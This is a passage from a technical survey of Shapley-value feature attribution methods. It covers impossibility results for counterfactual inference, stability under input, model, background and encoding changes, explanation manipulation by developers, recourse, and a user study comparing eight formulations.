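The applicant may also want to know what would happen to her score if she changed a feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that inferring this from the attributions can be no better than guessing. For example, one might infer that increasing a feature with a positive attribution would raise the score, or that changing a feature with a zero attribution would do nothing. The paper cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that some eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

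The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions satisfy efficiency relative to the average output over the background. Linearity here concerns models that are a sum of functions of one feature each, f(x) = f1(x1) + … + fd(xd). It requires feature j to get the attribution it would get if fj were the whole model. For such a model, the two properties together give

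$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

The effect of a small change depends only on how fj behaves near xj, but the attribution also depends on the average of fj over the background. We can therefore set the attribution to any number by changing fj only far from xj.

An example with one feature shows this. Suppose the background is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and we explain the input x = 0. Model A outputs x up to x = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 9. Model B outputs −x up to x = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 7. Both output 0 at x = 0 and average 0.5 over the background, so both get an attribution of −0.5. But slightly increasing x from 0 raises model A's output and lowers model B's. If we change model A's slope of 9 to 1, the model stays the same near the input, but the attribution goes from −0.5 to 0.

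The general result assumes that the background puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near x with a choice of simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Most neural networks in use meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

Now suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour near x, such as rising and falling. Let specificity be the probability that the rule correctly identifies a rising model, and sensitivity the probability that it correctly identifies a falling one, each taken for the worst case in its group. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

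$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove less than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they summarise the theorem as showing that no feature-attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The gradient, the model's slope at x, is not a complete method, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that it reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. Conditional attributions aren't linear in the required sense when features are dependent. Counterfactual SHAP isn't directly covered either, because in the theorem the background is fixed before the model is chosen. None of this shows that conditional attributions or counterfactual SHAP would predict the effects of changes well.

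*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on models with built-in explanations based on groups of features, calls it unsurprising that additive attributions fail on highly non-linear models. It presents its own impossibility result, for simple functions with one group of correlated features, as more striking. But models A and B are also simple, since each consists of two straight lines.

### How often the inference fails

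The theorem is about worst cases, so it doesn't show how attributions perform on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the family a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compare the signs of the attribution and the slope at x = 1. They state that the signs differ for at least a quarter of the models if the average of Xⁿ over the background lies between 1/2 and 1.

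This claim needs a further condition on the average of X. For n = 2 and a background with an average of zero, the signs differ for 29% to 31% of models, as claimed. With a single reference at 0.8, which also meets the stated condition, they differ for only about 2%. With a reference at 1.2, outside the stated range, they differ for about 98%.

When the reference r is close to x, the attribution is approximately the slope multiplied by x − r, so a user who knows which side of x the reference is on can work out the direction of the effect. Derived trends provide this information for counterfactual SHAP if its references are close enough.

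Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and used the attributions to predict the direction of the effect and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

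The rule used to predict direction may account for part of SHAP's poor result. It predicts that increasing a feature raises the output if the attribution is above some threshold. But even in a linear model with a positive weight, the marginal attribution is negative whenever the feature is below its average. The rule would therefore often fail, although the attribution and the average together give the right answer. Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a straight line from a reference to the input, did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its mean. That fits this explanation, because no value can be below the minimum.

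### Testing the change directly

A user with a specific question can avoid the inference altogether by evaluating the model at the changed inputs. To find out whether the output is sensitive to one feature near x, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest trying n random values in the relevant range and looking for a change in the output. A feature with no effect there never triggers a false alarm. If the output can't change faster than L times the feature, the probability of detecting a change of at least ε within a distance δ is at least

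$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially if several features change together. For ten features, they estimate about 20,000 evaluations for a probability above 90%. Their SHAP estimates needed more, roughly 50,000 for one tabular explanation (500 coalitions and 100 background samples), but SHAP returns a number for every feature.

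Direct evaluation is a clear way forward, at least for questions that a user can state precisely, although *Sum-of-Parts* criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for not offering one. It helps less when the user doesn't yet know which features to ask about. In that case, the user can choose which features to examine first from an attribution, then check that choice by direct evaluation.

For the applicant in the running example, two evaluations are enough to show that setting x1 to 0 on her form lowers her score by 6 and setting x3 to 0 lowers it by 2. The marginal attributions for x1 and x3 (2.75 and 0.75) don't equal these effects, and neither do the conditional ones (1.62 and 0.82).

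## Stability: how much the attributions move when little else does

If the applicant corrects a typing error in a field that the model ignores, her score stays the same, and she would expect her explanation to stay the same too. Attributions can also move because the lender retrains the model, replaces the background data, records a feature differently or reruns a sampling estimator with another random seed. A formulation can be stable under one of these changes but not another, so a stability score means little unless we know what the researchers varied and what they held fixed.

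### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) measure stability by the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest change in the attributions per unit of change in the input, within a distance r of x:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{0<\lVert x-x'\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}$$

Maximum sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues (2019), leaves out the division and reports the largest distance between the attributions. Bhatt and colleagues narrow the search to actual data points within the radius that get the same output as x, and also define an average over those points. Perturbation sensitivity, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use, divides the distance between the attributions by the change in output plus the small constant δ. This is the contrastivity ratio from the previous section, with a slightly perturbed x as the second input. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal,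 Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, includes a similar measure called relative output stability. On all of these measures, lower values mean more stable attributions.

In the next table, one feature of the running example's input (1, 1, 1) changes at a time. Each change has length 1, so the distances are also the ratios in the local Lipschitz estimate. The last two columns give the perturbation ratio, ignoring δ where the output changes.

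| Change | Change in output | Distance, marginal | Distance, conditional | Ratio, marginal | Ratio, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to 0 | 6 | 5.52 | 5.52 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| x2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.12 | 0 | 3.12/δ |
| x3 to 0 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.66 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The local Lipschitz estimate and unrestricted maximum sensitivity are both 5.52 for both formulations, because switching off x1 moves the attributions furthest. That movement isn't a fault, because the output drops by 6 and, by efficiency, the attributions' sum must also fall by 6, which requires them to move a distance of at least 6/√3, or 3.46. Only x2 can change without affecting the output, so when only inputs with equal outputs are compared, the maximum sensitivity is 0 for the marginal formulation and 3.12 for the conditional one.

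Changing x2, which the model doesn't use, moves the conditional attributions from (1.62, 1.07, 0.82) to (3.88, −1.07, 0.68). In these data, x1 = 1 is unlikely when x2 = 0, so x1 now gets more credit and x2 gets a negative attribution. Someone who wants to know what can be learned about the output from the features might accept this. The applicant with the typing error probably wouldn't, since the attribution to x1, the main reason for her score, more than doubled while the score stayed at 6.

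The perturbation ratio in this row grows without limit as δ shrinks. It is 312 when δ is 0.01 and about 3.1 million when δ is a millionth. A few such cases could dominate an average, so the ratio is better suited to ranking formulations than to measuring how unstable one of them is, though even the ranking may depend on δ.

Researchers want this ratio to be low when the second input is a small perturbation of the first, but high when the second input lies across the decision boundary and the ratio measures contrastivity. If the first input is close to the boundary, the same pair of points could be used for both tests, and a high ratio would count against a formulation on sensitivity but in its favour on contrastivity. So it is not very surprising that the filtered formulation ranked best of the eight on contrastivity and worst on sensitivity.

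Which method is more stable also depends on the dataset. With Bhatt and colleagues' restricted measure, the maximum sensitivity on medical data was 0.006 for SHAP and 0.028 for plain gradients, but on flower measurements it was 0.310 for SHAP and 0.068 for gradients. The results also depend on the radius and other details of the experiment. On income data, they report a maximum of 0.060 for SHAP within a radius of 2 and, in a separate experiment, 0.68 within a radius of 1. A larger neighbourhood around the same points can't have a smaller maximum, so the two experiments must differ in some other way, and values can be safely compared only within the same experiment.

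A method that returned (5, 0, 1) for every input would get a perfect score on every measure so far, but it would explain a prediction correctly only by luck. Exact Shapley attributions can't be the same for every input unless the model's output is constant, because efficiency requires their sum to change with the output. Estimators that don't enforce efficiency can return the same attributions for every input. For example, an amortiser whose output doesn't depend on its input would appear very stable, noise aside.

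### Bounds for different ways of removing features

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove limits on how far attributions can move. They assume that the model's output changes by at most L times the distance between inputs and never exceeds B in magnitude. For the conditional formulation, they also assume that a constant M limits how fast the distribution of the absent features shifts as the present ones change. They measure this shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For Shapley attributions with d features, the bounds on ‖φ − φ′‖ are as follows.

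| Removal rule | When the input changes | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline or marginal | 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖ | 2√d · largest gap between the two models on any input |
| Conditional | 2√d · (L + 2BM) · ‖x − x′‖ | 2√d · largest gap on inputs that can occur |

The extra term 2BM covers changes like the one we saw with x2. The model ignores x2, but changing it from 1 to 0 lowers the probability that x1 = 1 from 0.9 to 0.1, so the value of the coalition containing only x2 falls from 4.5 to 0.5.

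If the features are independent, M is zero and the two rules have the same bound. For normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues give a formula for M based on the covariance matrix. With two standardised features, M is 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9 and 5.0 at 0.99. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, B = 1, so the conditional bound replaces L with L + 3.1 and L + 10 respectively.

These are worst-case limits, and they can be very loose. If the features in the running example could take any value between 0 and 1, the model's output would change at a rate of at most 6.3, so the marginal bound for a change of length 1 would be 21.9, while the largest movement in the table was 5.52. A larger upper bound for conditional attributions means a weaker guarantee, but it doesn't prove that they are less stable for a given model.

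L is a property of the model, so one way to stabilise attributions is to train a smoother model. Lin and colleagues trained networks with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. On wine data, the Shapley attributions changed less under small input changes as weight decay increased, for all three removal rules. The smoother model may predict less well, but this approach stabilises the model as well as the explanation.

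### Retraining the model

The simplest way to measure stability under retraining is to train the model several times with different seeds, explain the same input each time, and report the distance between the attributions or the overlap between their top features. The researcher should also report how far the predictions moved, since a model that behaves differently should get a different explanation.

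Suppose retraining the running example's model produced the copy from an earlier section, which uses x2 in place of x1. The two models give the same output whenever x1 and x2 agree. For (1, 1, 1), the marginal attributions move from (2.75, 0, 0.75) to (0, 2.75, 0.75), a distance of 3.89. The conditional attributions only swap 1.62 and 1.07, a distance of 0.78. The conditional attributions, which were the unstable ones when the input changed, are about five times as stable as the marginal ones here.

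Lin and colleagues' bounds don't predict this difference. The models' outputs differ by 6 on some input with x1 ≠ x2, and such inputs make up 10% of the data, so the largest gap is 6 under either rule. How rare these inputs are doesn't affect the bound for the conditional formulation, which would be lower only if they never occurred.

Attributions can also be too stable when the model changes. To check for this, researchers replace a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and see whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stayed the same would presumably depend on something other than the model, such as the input alone. When Lin and colleagues ran this check on the wine network, removal-based attributions, which include Shapley values, lost their resemblance to the originals faster than attributions from two gradient-based methods did.

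*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) attaches an interval to each attribution to show how much it could change with a little more data. Each leaf of a decision tree predicts the share of its training cases that belong to the target class. If n of the N cases in a leaf belong to the class and m cases with unknown labels are added, the new share lies between n/(N + m) and (n + m)/(N + m). The user chooses the total number of extra cases. A pessimistic version finds the lowest and highest attribution over all ways to distribute these cases among the leaves and label them, while another version averages over the ways to distribute them. Both are feasible to compute because, for a fixed tree, a Shapley attribution is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions.

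If a tree has one split, its leaves predict 1/3 and 3/5, and half of the background reaches each leaf, then an input in the second leaf gets an attribution of 0.13. When the predictions come from 10 of 30 cases and 30 of 50, adding two extra cases gives a pessimistic interval from 0.11 to 0.14. When they come from 1 of 3 and 3 of 5, the interval runs from 0 to 0.21. The ordinary attribution is the same both times, but the second is based on only eight cases.

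The intervals leave out changes in the tree's splits, which are an important effect of retraining. Zhu and colleagues keep the splits fixed because they are interested in settings such as medicine, where users have worked to understand the tree. If the tree never splits on x2, the marginal interval for x2 is exactly zero, although a retrained tree might well split on x2 instead of x1.

### Hiding a feature with off-manifold inputs

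Slack and colleagues (2020) showed how a developer could exploit the fact that data don't constrain a model's outputs on inputs unlike them. The developer builds a classifier that discriminates on realistic inputs but not on the unrealistic combinations of feature values that an explainer generates. Its decisions about real people are still discriminatory, but the attributions largely describe its non-discriminatory behaviour.

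In a toy example, x1 is a protected feature and x2 is a harmless one, and both are independent fair coin flips. The data also contain ten other independent coin flips, each recorded in two fields, so the two fields always agree in a real application. The model returns x1 if all ten pairs agree and x2 otherwise, so its output for a real applicant never depends on x2.

For an applicant with every feature at 1, marginal attributions that described decisions about real people would be 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2. The actual values are 0.12 and 0.38. When a coalition contains only one field of a pair, the two fields disagree in half of the marginal formulation's draws. With ten pairs, most coalitions produce at least one mismatch, so the model usually returns x2 when the attributions are computed. With only one pair, x1 would still get 0.42.

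The conditional formulation gives 0.5 and 0, because it never separates the two fields. This fits the finding by Frye and colleagues, cited by Lin and colleagues, that conditional removal can uncover features hidden this way. Lin and colleagues confirmed the pattern by altering logistic regressions in ways that barely changed their predictions on the data. Attributions based on conditional removal moved less than those based on baseline or marginal removal.

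An auditor can't rely on this if the conditional distribution is poorly estimated, because a bad estimate also produces mismatched inputs. A check that takes less work is to compare the model's behavior on the explainer's synthetic inputs with its behavior on real ones. In the toy example, changing x2 never affects the output for a real application, so an auditor who tested this would find that the attribution of 0.38 has another source.

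### Changing the background or the encoding

An explanation can also change while the model stays the same. We can measure this by recomputing the attributions with several background samples or with each defensible encoding. Earlier, x1's marginal attribution had a standard error of 0.28 with 100 random background rows, and choosing the rows deliberately can shift it much more.

In the running example, a reference with x1 = 0 contributes 5.5 to x1's attribution on average, and a reference with x1 = 1 contributes nothing. If references with x1 = 0 make up 10% of the background instead of 50%, the marginal attributions change from (2.75, 0, 0.75) to (0.55, 0, 0.95), even though the model and the applicant's data stay the same. x3's attribution is larger than x1's whenever fewer than one reference in six has x1 = 0.

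*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes how Fool SHAP, a method by Laberge and colleagues, systematically selects background rows that reduce the attribution of a protected feature while keeping the sample close enough to the original distribution that an auditor doesn't notice. Baniecki and Biecek instead use a genetic algorithm to alter feature values until SHAP gives the attributions they want. Sarpong and Commey trace such manipulation to choices that users rarely see, and propose that researchers report the reference and value function with every attribution. An auditor should also draw the background independently.

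Hwang and colleagues show that ordinary data preparation can also change attributions. They kept an income model fixed and explained its prediction for one person twice, first with the person's exact age and then with ages grouped into twelve intervals, each represented by its median. Age fell from the most important feature to the fifth.

A simple linear model illustrates one reason. Suppose its output rises by 0.1 per year of age and the average age is 50. For a 30-year-old, age gets an attribution of −2. If we replace all ages below 50 with 40 and the rest with 60, with half of the people in each group, the average is still 50 but the attribution is only −1. This is correct for the input the model now receives, an age of 40. The intervals in Hwang and colleagues' example were only about six years wide, so their tree ensemble's output probably changed sharply near the age of the person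 in that example.

In a separate set of experiments, the ages were grouped before training and a new model was fitted for each grouping. The largest single change in rank was 20 positions. The dataset has only eight features, so the ranking must include the separate yes-or-no columns that encode each category. These results are weaker evidence that SHAP is unstable, because a model trained on coarse ages may really use age less. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the models' predictions as well as their attributions.

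The way race is encoded also affects its attribution. With one column per category, an explanation may credit both being White and not being Black. Hwang and colleagues add up the columns to get a total for race. Even with this total, merging White and Black people into one category brought the attribution of race close to zero on a public health insurance dataset. An auditor who received only the merged data could not detect a difference in treatment between those two groups.

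### Changing only the random seed

If the model, input, background and encoding are fixed, exact attributions don't change, but sampled ones vary between runs, as the KernelSHAP errors in the section on fidelity showed. The natural measure of this variation is the standard deviation of each attribution over repeated runs, or the share of runs in which the top feature stays the same.

The value function also affects this variation. Suppose we estimate the running example's attributions by averaging over 100 random orders, with every coalition value known exactly. The standard error for x1 is 0.025 under the marginal formulation and 0.11 under the conditional one. The conditional error is larger because the amount x1 adds when it joins ranges from 0.5 to 3, depending on whether x2 and x3 have already joined, whereas under the marginal formulation it is always either 2.5 or 3.

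The Shapley formula itself affects how much errors in the coalition values change the attributions. Lin and colleagues compare how much different rules can amplify these errors, measuring their total size as the Euclidean distance over all coalitions. For 22 features, the largest possible amplification is 0.30 for Shapley values, 0.001 for Banzhaf values and 4.8 for removing one feature at a time. Banzhaf values are the least sensitive of a broad class of rules, but they don't satisfy efficiency. Among rules that satisfy efficiency and keep each attribution between the feature's smallest and largest contribution, Shapley values are the least sensitive. As Lin and colleagues point out, multiplying every attribution by zero would remove all sensitivity to errors, but the attributions would be meaningless.

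An amortiser returns the same attributions every time for the same input, so rerunning it reveals no seed variation. The randomness comes from its training, so measuring it requires training several amortisers. Even if they agree perfectly, they could share an error.

### Combining the changes in one score

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a reliability index that covers several of these changes. For a random transformation τ, such as adding noise to the input or retraining the model, they define the drift Δ as the average distance between the original and the new attributions. The index is

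$$\mathrm{ERI}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)},\qquad \Delta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[d\bigl(\phi(x),\phi(\tau(x))\bigr)\bigr]$$

so that 1 means no movement at all. Separate versions cover input noise, redundant features, model updates, shifts in the data and changes over time. The average suits ordinary use better than a maximum, which describes the worst case.

With Euclidean distance, the index depends on the units of the output. Changing x2 in the running example gives the conditional formulation an index of 0.24. If we express the output in units ten times as large, the index rises to 0.76, although the explanation is the same. Scaling the attributions first, or using a distance between rankings, avoids this problem.

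When features are redundant, a stability measure has to define what should stay the same. Sengupta and colleagues give the example that recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit shouldn't change which factor looks important. Their axiom requires the difference between two explanations to shrink to zero as one feature becomes a copy of another. The first explanation comes from the full input, with the copy's attribution deleted afterwards. The second comes from an input in which the two features have already been merged. They derive guarantees for this kind of merging and state that SHAP fails under redundancy.

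Whether a formulation fails depends on how the deletion is done. In a simplified version, x1 and x2 always agree, and merging them leaves a model with only x1 and x3, whose attributions are (2.75, 0.75). The marginal attributions of the full input are (2.75, 0, 0.75), so deleting x2 gives a perfect match and deleting x1 gives a large error. The conditional attributions are (1.33, 1.33, 0.83), so deleting either copy loses half of their joint credit and leaves a distance of 1.42. Adding the copies' attributions together instead gives (2.67, 0.83) and reduces the distance to 0.12. The remaining gap is a real effect of redundancy, since an extra copy makes it more likely that one of the pair joins early, which changes the average over orders.

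Sengupta and colleagues report that SHAP and gradient-based methods are often unreliable, while measures of statistical dependence such as mutual information score higher. But they note that mutual information doesn't explain individual inputs. It gives one number per feature for the whole dataset, so that number can't change when a single input does. On that part of the test, it has the same advantage as the constant explanation. Sengupta and colleagues present the index as an addition to tests of faithfulness, and it shouldn't be used without one.

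### Averaging over neighbours

Smoothing the attributions afterwards is an alternative to choosing a more stable formulation. Bhatt and colleagues explain an input by a weighted average of its nearest neighbours' Shapley attributions, giving closer neighbours more weight. They compare this to a doctor who draws on similar past patients. The next table gives the sensitivity before and after averaging.

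| Dataset | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.68 → 0.52 |
| Flowers | 0.22 → 0.13 | 1.20 → 1.18 |
| Medical | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.83 → 0.72 |

Typical changes in the attributions shrink by a third or more, but the largest changes shrink much less, and hardly at all on the flower data. This reduction is an empirical result, since the accompanying inequality shows only that the sensitivity of a weighted average of explanation methods is no greater than the same weighted average of their sensitivities.

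By linearity, the averaged attributions are still Shapley values, but of a different game, so they add up to the neighbours' average difference from the background rather than the difference for the input being explained. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of (1, 1, 1) are equally close and each differ from it in one feature. Averaging their marginal attributions gives (0.75, 0, 0.08), which sums to 0.83 instead of 3.5. Real neighbours in a large dataset are usually much closer than this. But where the model changes sharply, which is where the original attributions were least stable, the average will describe the neighbours better than the applicant.

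### When a useful explanation has to jump

The applicant may want an explanation mainly to learn how to get accepted, which researchers call recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that this aim conflicts with stability. They call a method recourse sensitive if its attributions point to changes that benefit the user, as defined by a utility function. A method is robust if a small change in the input can't cause a large change in the attributions. No single attribution method can have both properties for all models.

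Suppose a model with a single feature x accepts anyone with x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1, and people can change x by at most 1.5. A person at −0.6 can only succeed by moving down, because 1 is too far away, and a person at 0.6 can likewise only succeed by moving up. If the sign of the attribution gives the direction, it must be negative at −0.6 and positive at 0.6. If the attribution also changes continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point gets no direction, although acceptance is within reach.

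Shapley attributions avoid the jump here by giving up recourse. If the score is |x|, the marginal attribution is |x| minus its average over the background. This changes continuously, but it is the same at −0.6 and 0.6, so it can't show that one person should decrease x and the other increase it. Counterfactual explanations would usually give both people the right direction, but that direction would switch abruptly near zero, where the nearest favourable outcomes on either side are equally close. Fokkema and colleagues' theorem also applies to counterfactual explanations.

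The result doesn't rule out stable recourse for every model. If the model accepted only people with x ≥ 1, the attribution could be positive for everyone it rejected, so it wouldn't need to change sign. Fokkema and colleagues identify classes of continuous functions where recourse sensitivity is possible, and suggest returning a set of attributions when one isn't enough. The person in the middle would see both directions and could choose the easier one. If an interface displayed only the first attribution in the set, the jump would return.

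## Eight formulations compared on the metrics and with analysts

No formulation has come out ahead on every criterion so far, and many of the comparisons used models with only two or three features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues designed their study to find out how large the differences are on real models and whether the people who read the explanations notice them, both of which matter when choosing a formulation for real use.

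The comparison used ten dataset–model pairs, with a logistic regression and a tree ensemble trained on each of five datasets. Four are public and cover maternal health, German credit applicants, personal income and home-equity loans. The fifth contains card payments from a working fraud-detection system. All the attributions came from the amortisers described in the section on fidelity.

### Scores on the metrics

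The researchers report average ranks for attribution error, sparsity, contrastivity and perturbation sensitivity. They ranked the formulations from 1 (best) to 8 within each dataset–model pair, so the middle of the scale is 4.5. For deletion and insertion, they averaged the scores rather than ranks. Lower is better in every column of the table except insertion.

| Formulation | Sparsity (rank) | Contrastivity (rank) | Sensitivity (rank) | Deletion | Insertion |
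|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 3.97 ± 2.74 | 4.40 ± 2.99 | 4.10 ± 2.86 | **0.11 ± 0.08** | 0.88 ± 0.20 |
| Mean baseline | 4.39 ± 2.39 | 4.65 ± 1.56 | 5.21 ± 1.84 | 0.19 ± 0.13 | 0.83 ± 0.13 |
| Uniform | 5.25 ± 2.30 | 6.09 ± 2.20 | **2.81 ± 1.73** | 0.15 ± 0.24 | 0.76 ± 0.14 |
| Marginal | 4.40 ± 1.34 | 4.14 ± 1.93 | 3.66 ± 1.57 | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.75 ± 0.09 |
| Joint-marginal | 4.98 ± 1.95 | 5.38 ± 1.22 | 3.51 ± 1.50 | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.75 ± 0.09 |
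| Conditional | 5.68 ± 1.65 | 3.92 ± 1.09 | 4.73 ± 1.66 | 0.16 ± 0.11 | 0.77 ± 0.09 |
| Counterfactual | 5.17 ± 2.23 | 5.94 ± 1.97 | 5.21 ± 2.66 | 0.20 ± 0.08 | 0.77 ± 0.09 |
| Filtered | **2.15 ± 1.31** | **1.47 ± 0.69** | 6.77 ± 1.42 | 0.18 ± 0.08 | **0.95 ± 0.05** |

The filtered formulation scores best on sparsity, contrastivity and insertion but is the most sensitive to small changes in the input. The zero baseline has the best deletion score. The researchers describe the marginal and joint-marginal formulations as the most balanced. That description fits the marginal formulation better, since joint-marginal is below average on sparsity and contrastivity.

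Whether these differences are reliable depends on what the reported spreads measure. The researchers call them standard errors in one place and standard deviations in another. If they are standard errors, hardly any two formulations differ reliably. They are more likely to be standard deviations, because many are about 2.3, the standard deviation of ranks assigned at random. In that case, the standard error of an average over ten pairs is about a third of the reported spread.

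On that more generous reading, the filtered formulation leads on contrastivity by about six standard errors, which is almost certainly a real difference for these datasets. It leads on sparsity by about two. The zero baseline leads the marginal formulation on deletion by about one standard error, which isn't enough to recommend the zero baseline.

The zero baseline's ranks vary even more than random ranks would. It must have ranked near the top for some pairs and near the bottom for others, so few of its ranks are close to its averages of about 4. One likely reason is that zero means something different in each dataset. It could be an ordinary value in one column, an impossible value in another and an arbitrary category code in a third.

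The conditional formulation ranked as more sensitive than the marginal one, at 4.73 against 3.66, although the researchers had expected it to give smoother attributions. It is also more sensitive in the running example, at least when x2 changes. But the measured gap is only about one and a half standard errors, and the conditional amortiser was one of the two least accurate, so the gap is weak evidence about the formulations themselves.

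Deletion, the study's main measure of faithfulness, gives the marginal, joint-marginal and conditional formulations the same score, 0.16, even though they differ on whether a feature that the model ignores should get any credit.

Using only two types of model may also have made some formulations look more alike than they usually are. In a logistic regression, the mean-baseline, marginal and joint-marginal attributions of the log odds are identical. The study's risk scores run from 0 to 1, so it probably explained probabilities instead, and for those the three attributions differ somewhat. Even so, they could differ only a little in the half of the ten pairs that used logistic regression.

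### What the participants decided and reported

*Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) divides evaluations into three standard kinds. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no users, human-grounded evaluation gives laypeople a simplified task, and application-grounded evaluation involves the real users in their real setting. All the scores in the table above are functionally-grounded. The second half of the study is somewhere between human-grounded and application-grounded.

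The study's 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, or about 100 each. Twenty-eight rated their knowledge of machine learning as moderate or high, and 25 already knew about Shapley explanations. Only 10% to 38% claimed domain knowledge, depending on the dataset. The group probably resembled data scientists more than fraud analysts.

Every participant saw the same screen layout, with the model's score, how that score compared with others, a bar chart of the four largest attributions, and short sentences generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". A separate panel listed the raw feature values and showed the distribution of each numerical feature. The formulation used to compute the attributions varied at random from case to case, and participants did not know which one they were seeing. Some cases came with no explanation. Participants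 marked each case as a risk or not, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

Because cases vary in difficulty and people vary in confidence, the researchers used mixed-effects models, which are regressions that give each participant their own baseline. They also controlled for the dataset, the type of model, the participant's experience, how uncertain the model was and how far its score was from the truth.

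The next table gives the results as odds ratios, except for decision time, which is a multiplier. An odds ratio of 2 means twice the odds of a correct decision, a "clear" rating or a higher level of confidence. Results are relative to showing no explanation, except for clarity, which is relative to the average of the eight formulations. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Formulation | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence | Typical decision time |
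|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 ± 0.20 | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 1.20 ± 0.15 | 1.16 ± 0.05 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.17 ± 0.14 | 1.49 ± 0.19 | 1.03 ± 0.04 |
| Uniform | 0.84 ± 0.16 | 0.79 ± 0.09 | 1.02 ± 0.13 | 1.11 ± 0.05 |
| Marginal | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.01 ± 0.04 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.52 ± 0.19 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.06 ± 0.05 |
| Conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.23 ± 0.14 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.04 |
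| Counterfactual | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 1.25 ± 0.16 | 1.55 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0.04 |
| Filtered | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 1.30 ± 0.16 | 1.04 ± 0.05 |

None of the effects on accuracy is reliable, but explanations may still affect it. If participants were right in 80% of cases without an explanation, the 95% interval for accuracy would run from 76% to 87% with the joint-marginal formulation and from 68% to 81% with the marginal formulation. With standard errors this large, the study would miss a true rise from 80% to 85% more often than not, even though many companies would value such a rise highly.

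The researchers also conclude that the choice of formulation has no meaningful effect on review time, but their table doesn't quite support this. Participants typically took 16% longer with the zero baseline than with no explanation, and 11% longer with the uniform formulation. Both increases are larger than chance would easily produce, and participants found these two formulations more confusing than average. Both differences almost disappear on the slowest reviews, which the researchers treat as the complex cases.

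Clarity varied the most. Participants found only the joint-marginal formulation reliably clearer than average, and they found the zero-baseline, filtered and uniform explanations more confusing. The researchers suggest that attributions that describe the model may be easier to follow than ones that depend on complex distributions. The screen design may also explain the result. The panel of raw values showed each feature's own distribution, and the joint-marginal formulation draws absent features from those distributions, so participants could see what each bar was measured against. A zero-baseline bar for a 30-year-old compares her with someone aged 0, and nothing on the screen would indicate that comparison.

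Confidence rose most with the conditional formulation, which had an odds ratio of 1.58. If 30% of participants' decisions had been "strong" without an explanation, that ratio would raise the share to about 40%. The counterfactual and mean-baseline formulations had similar effects. The filtered formulation had a smaller effect that was barely statistically significant, and results for the other four can't be distinguished from those with no explanation. So the researchers' statement that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is too strong.

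The mean baseline raised confidence by much more than the marginal formulation did (1.49 against 1.11), which is puzzling because the two should produce similar attributions for the logistic regressions. Either the tree ensembles account for nearly all of the difference, or some of it comes from the amortisers or from chance. The researchers compared each formulation with the control but not with the other formulations.

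The researchers describe higher confidence without higher accuracy as a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. A larger error in the model's score sharply reduced the odds that a participant decided correctly (odds ratio 0.19), as one would expect if people largely followed the score. But this estimate pools cases with and without explanations. To show that explanations cause automation bias, the researchers would need to test whether people accepted wrong scores more often when they saw an explanation. They have released all 3,735 reviews, so others could run this test.

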